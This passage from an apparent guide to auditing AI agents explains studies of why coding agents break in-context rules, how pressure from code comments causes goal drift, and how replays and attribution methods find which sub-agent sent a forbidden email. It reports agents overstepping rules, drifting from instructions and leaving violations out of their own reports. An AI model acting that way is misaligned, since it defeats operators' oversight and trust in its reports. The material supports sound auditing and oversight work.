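Far less is known about why agents break rules that are still in their context. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested several commonly suspected causes using one simple rule, which required every function that Claude Code wrote or modified to begin with a marker comment. The experiment covered 16,050 functions across 1,650 sessions, most of which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the rule, the agent added the marker to none of 1,669 functions, so the markers in the other sessions were an effect of the rule.

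| What McMillan varied | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Length of the instruction file (25, 100, 250 or 500 lines) | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom in five steps | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| One file, two files, or two plus files in subdirectories | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Without or with a contradicting instruction in a second file | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect by at least ten to one. The results for position and number of files are weaker, and effects of up to about 6 percentage points remain possible. A 500-line file is also short compared with the history of a long session, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules loaded days earlier in a session.

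The task made a much bigger difference. Adherence was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar, a gap of 26 points. The two tasks differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't show that editing existing code in itself lowers adherence.

McMillan also found that adherence fell as a session went on. The odds of compliance dropped by 5.6% on average with each additional function, which would take adherence from 75% to about 63% after ten more functions. The decline was steep on the analytics page, slower on the sidebar and absent on average in a third task, so the 5.6% describes none of them well. McMillan found this pattern while exploring the data, and a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

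In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. After that, the agent still added the marker to 55% of functions. An agent that had lost the rule would have added it to none, so the agent seems to have still had the rule but applied it inconsistently. To test whether the earlier work caused the omissions, an auditor could request the fifteenth function in a fresh session with the same code.

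#### Bans and required acts

McMillan's rule requires an act, and adherence to it declined, whereas Gamage found that agents gradually stop following bans as a conversation gets deeper but keep doing what they are required to do. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for individual rules in only four, and most of the decline comes from one ban, on bullet points. By turn 25, Mistral Large 3's compliance with that ban was down to 20%, and Qwen 3.5's had fallen from 60% at turn 5 to 10%. Mistral also lapsed on a ban on code blocks, but its compliance with the other three bans was still at least 87% at turn 25. Gemma 4 followed every rule at every depth in the same conversations. From the start, Qwen often left out a required closing tag.

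The agents' own earlier answers may explain part of this difference. Once an agent has used bullet points, they stay in the history as an example to copy, and so do earlier incident numbers that it was right to include. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from fading attention to the rule. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a kind of replay that could separate them, called a healed history, in which the auditor removes the bullet points from the earlier answers and leaves everything else unchanged.

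Gamage separated the effect of length from that of content. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, raised the failure rate. Gamage then replaced them with neutral descriptions of similar length, which produced 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the context may therefore matter more than its length, though Gamage ran this test on only these two models.

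Whether rules fade in ordinary coding work is also unsettled, since Dhuri's test of fading was inconclusive.

### Competing pressures

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the objectives in an agent's instructions, often under pressure toward a competing goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested it by giving coding agents an instruction that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments supporting the opposite value. For example, one instruction required putting passwords in the code, while a comment written as a colleague's security review warned against it. The researchers also reversed the instruction and the comments, giving four experiments for each pair of values. They ran each experiment ten times with each of three models.

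GPT-5 mini followed an instruction to export personal data without anonymizing it, but violated that instruction almost every time once comments argued for privacy. When comments argued for security over speed, its violation rate rose from 0% at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Under pressure in the opposite direction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted away from privacy or security, but Grok Code Fast 1 did drift away from privacy.

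These results help explain why the contradiction in McMillan's experiment had no effect. The second file contained an objection to a comment style, and comment style has little to do with the values a model learns in training. A contradiction that appeals to one of those values has a much stronger effect, so an auditor searching the context for contradictions should check emails and code comments as well as instructions.

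Saebo and colleagues shuffled the order of the 12 requests in each run, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise over time. But the agent had also read more of the opposing comments by the time it reached the later requests. Showing the agent all the comments before the first request would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of a long session. The researchers say their causal analysis was limited.

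### Why patterns in the logs are not enough

Logs are far easier to analyze than replays, but correlations in them can be misleading. Suppose 80% of the assistant's violations happen after a compaction, and 80% of its requests to email outsiders do too. The violation rate per request is then the same before and after compaction, so the 80% figure is not evidence that compaction causes violations.

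Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem with a public collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the designers had used that form for 84.6% of the test tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that service responses are more or less dangerous.

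A change in the mix of work can also hide a decline in adherence. Toward the end of McMillan's sessions, the agent was writing more page and layout files, where it nearly always added the marker, so adherence seemed to recover. Within the component files of the analytics page, adherence fell from 98% to 66% and then to 14%.

Gamage's data are open to a similar misreading. Agents with more text in their context failed more often, but the results from the two models that received neutral text did not support length as the cause.

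An auditor can adjust for differences recorded in the log, such as file type, but not for unrecorded ones. A replay avoids this problem because both versions start from the same session. Such tests are still uncommon. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working session partway through and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

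### Causes that act together

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two causes reinforce each other. Suppose compaction has dropped the email rule, and a colleague's message also says that suppliers need quick replies. The auditor replays the session in all four combinations:

| | No message about quick replies | Message about quick replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule present | 2% | 10% |
| Rule missing | 20% | 60% |

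Restoring the rule lowers the 60% violation rate that the auditor observed by 50 points, and deleting the message lowers it by 40. Making both changes lowers it by only 58 points, which is less than the sum of 90 because some violations depend on both causes and are counted in full in each single replay.

The Shapley value, from game theory, splits the total between the causes by averaging each one's effect over the possible orders in which they occur. Losing the rule adds 18 points if it happens first and 50 if the message is already there, an average of 34. The message adds 8 points if it comes first and 40 if the rule is already lost, an average of 24, and the two averages add up to 58. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimator for steps in an agent's run, but has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes. For an operator, the four rates are usually more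 useful than the split, because they show that restoring the rule alone leaves a 10% violation rate.

Causes can also mask each other. If the rule is missing and a message contradicts it, the agent may still fail when the auditor only deletes the message or only restores the rule. An auditor who tried only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the rule whatever the context.

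### How many runs a comparison takes

Detecting a failure takes few runs. If the assistant breaks a rule 10% of the time, 29 runs have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. Finding the cause means comparing two rates, and chance affects both of them. For rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed in each condition is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference. To distinguish 10% from 20%:

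n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

The auditor therefore needs about 200 runs in each condition, or 400 in all, nearly 14 times as many as it took to detect the problem.

| Violation rates to distinguish | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | About 80 |
| 13% and 30%, as in the inbox experiment | About 90 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |

Large effects take far fewer runs to confirm. If restoring a rule reduces violations from 60% to zero, as in Chen's replay, ten runs per condition have about an 83% chance of detecting the reduction. This figure comes from an exact test because the formula is unreliable for samples this small. Interactions take more runs. Measuring one involves four rates instead of two, which doubles the variance, so each of the four conditions needs twice as many runs, for four times the total with an effect of the same size.

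As with probes, the runs should come from many sessions, since the cause may differ between them. Replaying 20 sessions ten times in each condition, and comparing the conditions within each session, also controls for differences in how likely each session was to lead the agent to break the rule.

An auditor with a limited budget can reasonably start with the replay most likely to show a large effect. If a rule is missing from the context, that is the replay that puts it back. The operator may not need to wait for the result, because reinserting a rule after every compaction added only about 47 tokens each time in Chen's tests, far fewer than 400 long replays would use. The operator can make that change first and have the auditor measure whether violations fall.

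## Finding out which sub-agent was responsible

A replay can show that an agent sent an email because it lacked a rule. When several agents share the work, the operator also has to find out where the rule went missing and which agent to change.

Suppose the office assistant still has its rule against emailing outsiders without a manager's approval. It gives a sub-agent the task "Arrange Thursday's delivery with the supplier and tell me the time." The sub-agent has a mail tool but not the rule, and it emails the supplier. Asking which agent was responsible can then mean three different things:

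| Question | Answer in this case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent performed the forbidden act? | The sub-agent | A mail log that identifies the sender |
| Which agent failed to pass on the rule? | The assistant | The delegation message and the full text that the sub-agent received |
| Which change would have prevented the violation? | Possibly several | A replay of each change |

If the auditor reports only which sub-agent sent the email, the operator may replace a sub-agent that followed every instruction it had. The labeling rules in *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, avoid this. They allow more than one responsible agent, but exclude an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action also contributed to the failure.

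The assistant is at fault for the omission only if passing on rules was its job. If the operator assumed the software would load the instruction file into every agent, the mistake was in the setup. To prevent the failure, the operator could have required the assistant to repeat the rule when delegating, written it into the sub-agent's own instructions, or removed the mail tool. Any of these might have worked, so there may be no single cause.

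### Which instructions a sub-agent receives

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, each sub-agent works in its own context window with its own system prompt, and returns only a summary. dak-dev's *Agents*, an unofficial course page, explains that a sub-agent also loads CLAUDE.md files in the normal way, but that the delegation message is the only channel from the main agent. For a rule in Claude Code, this means:

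| Where the rule is | Does a new sub-agent receive it? |
|---|---|
| Project CLAUDE.md | Yes |
| The sub-agent's own definition | Yes |
| The main agent's system prompt | No, because the sub-agent's own prompt replaces it |
| An earlier message from the user | Only if the main agent repeats it |
| The main conversation's saved notes | Only if the main agent repeats them |

The last two rows don't apply to a fork, which inherits the parent conversation.

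Information can also be lost when the sub-agent reports back to the assistant. If the sub-agent's summary is "Delivery confirmed for 10 a.m.", the assistant may have no record that the sub-agent sent an email, so questioning the assistant won't reveal the violation.

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, every custom agent in the coding agent Codex needs its own developer instructions, but it inherits settings such as the model and the sandbox mode (which limits what the agent can do on the machine) from the parent session if its file omits them. The parent's sandbox restrictions can therefore apply to a sub-agent automatically, although a custom agent's file can override them.

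Vendors change these arrangements, so the auditor should test the installed version. The auditor can put a different nonsense word in each place where rules are stored, start a sub-agent, and search its first model call for those words. This is more reliable than asking the sub-agent, which might open the instruction file to answer.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's policy. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini, though the low rate for Opus 4.6 came partly from caution that also left more tasks unfinished. Violations were concentrated in cases where data crossed from one department to another and the agent handling it lacked the policy of the department it came from. This is the closest published evidence to the supplier case, but it is only a correlation. To find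 out how many violations the missing policy caused, an auditor would have to repeat the same cases with the policy supplied.

### Automated failure attribution

Tracing a failure by hand is slow. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts hired to read logs of failed runs each needed about 31 minutes per log, and the logs averaged 33 steps. Automated failure attribution gives this job to a language model. The model receives the log of a failed run, sometimes with the correct answer to the task, and returns two labels, the responsible agent and the decisive step.

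In the best-known benchmark, Who&When, a step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest such step gets the label. Researchers score the agent and the step separately because naming the agent is much easier. In a 30-step log divided equally among three agents, a random guess names the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in 30. The step is often more useful to the operator because it shows what to fix. If the assistant delegated without passing on the rule at step 3, the delegation message needs fixing, whereas if it accepted a summary without checking it at step 20, the checking does.

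*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the best results from the original 2025 study, in which some methods did worse than random guessing. More recent studies report higher figures:

- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave newer models the same benchmark, which has short logs averaging 9 steps and long ones averaging 29.
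- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received as well as what it wrote.
- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested a method that examines how agents use the information they receive, on 1,228 failed runs.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
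| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues supplied the correct answer to each task, and without those answers the figures for complete records fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Zheng and colleagues' results for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 logs. Opus 4.8 named the right step slightly more often than Opus 5, at 39.3%, but with 28 logs that difference would be a single log.

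#### What fuller records add

When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the system description, the same method identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. They also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them. In the supplier case, a log of outputs likewise shows that the sub-agent wrote the email but not whether the rule was in its context, so an auditor can't tell whether the sub-agent ignored the rule or never received it.

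Early mistakes are hard to find even with complete records. In one of the three systems, the method found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. A lead agent that leaves out a rule when it delegates a task usually does so early, long before anyone sees the forbidden email that results.

#### Examining handoffs

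An agent can pass on a mistake without having made it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. BLADE looks for the point where such an error enters:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depended on.
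2. For up to two of those sources per step, it judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole log again with these findings attached and chooses the decisive step, which can be a step without any findings.

Knowing only the dependencies gave mixed results. Adding the judgments about use raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets where the researchers tested this.

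The 57.6% average is probably too optimistic for real failures. In three of the five sets, researchers replayed a run up to some step and inserted an error, so they knew where it was. BLADE found 56.6% to 80.9% of those steps, but only 54.0% of the faulty steps in the short logs of natural failures and 31.0% in the long ones. Inserted errors can also leave clues to their location. In 636 of the 811 runs from one system, a progress record revealed the altered step, and Guo and colleagues had to remove that record before testing.

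#### Other sources of evidence

Auditors can have the agents vote on which of them was responsible. In *POIROT* (2026), the agents voted privately, and their combined vote did better than a single model acting as judge in all nine configurations tested. Auditors should still treat the votes as leads, because agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often left violations out of their own reports.

With open models, researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations as it reads a log. Zheng and colleagues' probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the decisive step in the short logs 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Some of this accuracy may come from regularities in the benchmark, because the probe learned from labeled logs of the same kind, and even a probe on a half-billion-parameter model reached 36.5%.

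#### Several reasonable answers

The label depends on how researchers define a decisive step. Suppose the office also has an agent that reviews outgoing mail, and it lets the supplier email through. By the Who&When definition, the assistant is responsible, because adding the rule to its delegation message would have prevented the email. Chen and colleagues would name the reviewer, because they blame an agent whose job was to catch a mistake while the system could still recover from it.

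Experts given the same instructions still disagree about which steps caused a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one of the experts hired by In and colleagues, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In a case like the birthplace question, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them. They argue that earlier benchmarks understated what models can do by accepting only one answer.

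They also recommend combining models from different companies. On logs from a hand-built system, the best single model scored 0.44 for agreement with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores 0.13. Combinations of three models scored 0.48 to 0.50. A ranked list of suspects is enough for an auditor to decide which replays to run first.

#### From failed tasks to broken rules

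All of these benchmarks use failed tasks, so nobody knows how accurate the methods are on rule violations. The supplier email may have succeeded as a task, with the delivery arranged on time, and then there is no failure to explain. Violations are easier to trace in one respect, because the mail log usually shows which agent acted. But the omission may be harder to find than a wrong calculation, because the auditor has to notice that a sentence is missing from a delegation message. Before using such a method, an auditor should test it on violations with known causes, for example by removing a rule from one agent at a time.

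### Dividing responsibility by replay

A model that reads a log can only predict what would have happened if a step had been different. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, picks the earliest step whose correction it predicts would have reversed the outcome, but does not test that prediction. If the system can be replayed, an auditor can correct the step and rerun the system, much as Chen's compaction experiment swapped the summarizing and acting models.

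Suppose the auditor replays the delivery task with and without the email rule in each agent's context:

| | Sub-agent has the rule | Sub-agent lacks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant has the rule | 0% | 40% |
| Assistant lacks the rule | 10% | 60% |

The Shapley value can divide the 60% between the two agents by averaging the effect of each agent's loss of the rule over the two possible orders:

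| Order of loss | Added by the assistant | Added by the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | 10 − 0 = 10 points | 60 − 10 = 50 points |
| Sub-agent first | 60 − 40 = 20 points | 40 − 0 = 40 points |
| Average | 15 points | 45 points |

The shares add up to 60 points. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the unique fair division rule. More exactly, it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, causes with identical effects get equal shares, a cause with no effect gets zero, and a cause's share of two outcomes combined equals the sum of its shares of each.

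Restoring the rule to one agent at a time would again count some violations twice, attributing 50 points to the sub-agent and 20 to the assistant.

The sub-agent's share of 45 points measures the effect of its not having the rule. This doesn't necessarily mean that the sub-agent made a mistake, because the assistant may be the reason it didn't have the rule. To test this, the auditor can add one sentence about approval to the delegation message in the case where only the assistant has the rule. If violations fall from 40% to nearly zero, passing on the rule would have prevented most of them.

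The auditor can also change who appears to be speaking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In the supplier case, the auditor could present the delegation message as a user's request to see whether the sub-agent follows another agent less critically than a user.

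The shares are calculated from estimated rates, so they are uncertain too. With 100 replays in each of the four conditions, each share has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the assistant's 15 points could reasonably be anything from 8 to 22. The number of replays needed also grows quickly, because each additional agent doubles the number of combinations. Five agents have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, so ten agents would take 102,400 replays at 100 per combination.

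Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a version of the Shapley value that avoids the reruns. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to a method that removes one message at a time and replays the rest. An auditor can also average over a random selection of orders, or test only the two or three agents that handled the forbidden act.

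### Sampling small sub-agents

If a sub-agent does 2% of the work, a random sample of 100 traces (records of one agent's work on one task) will include about two of its traces, with a 13% chance of including none. Even if the sub-agent breaks a rule in 30% of its traces, the sample has only a 45% chance of including any of those violations.

The auditor can instead draw 50 traces from the small sub-agent and 50 from all the other agents. Suppose 15 of the first group and 1 of the second contain a violation. Simply pooling them gives 16%, which is far too high, so each group needs a weight equal to its share of the work, the same principle as weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection:

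overall rate = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.6%

This design gives a usable estimate of 30%, plus or minus about 13 points, for the sub-agent. The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.9 points compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 100.

A sub-agent's share of the work may differ greatly from its share of the occasions when a rule applies. A mail sub-agent might perform 2% of the steps but send 80% of the outside emails. To estimate how often the email rule is followed, the auditor should weight that sub-agent's results by 80% rather than 2%.

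An audit can miss small sub-agents for two reasons. If the auditor samples only main conversations, a sub-agent may appear only as a summary, so the auditor also needs the sub-agent's own traces. Some systems also assemble a new team for each task and may give the agents different names every time. Grouping the agents by role and tools gives the auditor enough traces of each kind to compare.

### Attribution errors in a ranking of agents

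An operator may want to rank agents by how many violations each one caused and fix the worst first. A fairly accurate attribution method can still get this ranking wrong, because its errors tend to be uneven across agents. In one of Chen and colleagues' systems, the method they tested identified the responsible agent 53% of the time when it was a data-processing agent but only 22% when it was a web agent.

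Suppose an assistant, a mail agent and a scheduling agent caused 100 violations between them. The method attributes 90% of the assistant's violations, 40% of the mail agent's and 80% of the scheduling agent's to the correct agent. It wrongly attributes the rest of the mail and scheduling agents' violations to the assistant, because the assistant delegated the work, and the rest of the assistant's violations to the mail agent.

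| Agent | Violations caused | Violations attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | 50 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
| Scheduler | 30 | 24 |
| Assistant | 20 | 18 + 30 + 6 = 54 |

The method is right in 62 of 100 cases, close to the accuracy in the benchmarks, but it ranks the agents in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Analyzing more violations would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the auditor knows these error rates from cases with confirmed causes, they can estimate the true counts, as with grader errors. But the result is sensitive to chance. If the method had attributed 25 violations to the mail agent and 51 to the assistant, the correction would give the mail agent 60 instead of 50. It is safer to confirm a random sample of the violations attributed to each agent by replay before changing anything.

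A ranking by counts also penalizes agents that do more of the relevant work. An agent that breaks a rule on 20 of 1,000 occasions follows it better than one that breaks it on 5 of 20.

When agents work in sequence, later agents also inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier fixes. An agent late in the sequence would therefore look worse than an equally good agent at the start. To compare them fairly, the auditor can start both from the same clean state.

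### What the logs must record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict about what an agent did. The table applies them to the supplier email.

| Condition | What the log needs in this case |
|---|---|
| The action is recoverable | The email's full text, recipient and time, not just an entry that a mail tool ran |
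| The surrounding phases are visible | Earlier attempts, blocked messages, retries, approvals and handoffs |
| The rule is checkable | Every field the rule depends on, including who approved which message and when |
| Responsibility is traceable | The chain from the sub-agent that sent the email back to the assistant and the user who made the request |
| The evidence is trustworthy | Protection against later changes to the log |

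One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If outside emails require approval but the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't tell whether any of those emails broke the rule, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict beside "comply" and "violate". An auditor should report the number of undecidable cases separately, because counting them as passes would reward poor record-keeping.

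Answering all three questions about responsibility also requires logging the complete input to each model call, the exact delegation message, and an identifier linking each sub-agent to the call that started it. The log should include the versions of the model and instruction files, because nobody can replay the session faithfully without them.

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing one breaks the links that follow. At level 3, entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Signing a log afterwards can reveal only changes made after the signing.

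Detailed logging doesn't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks each action before it runs and writes signed, linked records, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it records the immediate agent and session more reliably than the full chain of delegation, which an auditor needs to find out which agent left out the rule. The researchers' evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit on a deployed system.

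When logs are missing, the text may still contain some information about which agent wrote it. Another of their tools adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's wording as it writes. In tests with four to six agents, the tool matched 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its score for identifying agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, while the alternatives reached at most 4.2%. The signal can help show which agent wrote the supplier email, but not whether a manager had approved the email or whether the sub-agent had received the rule.
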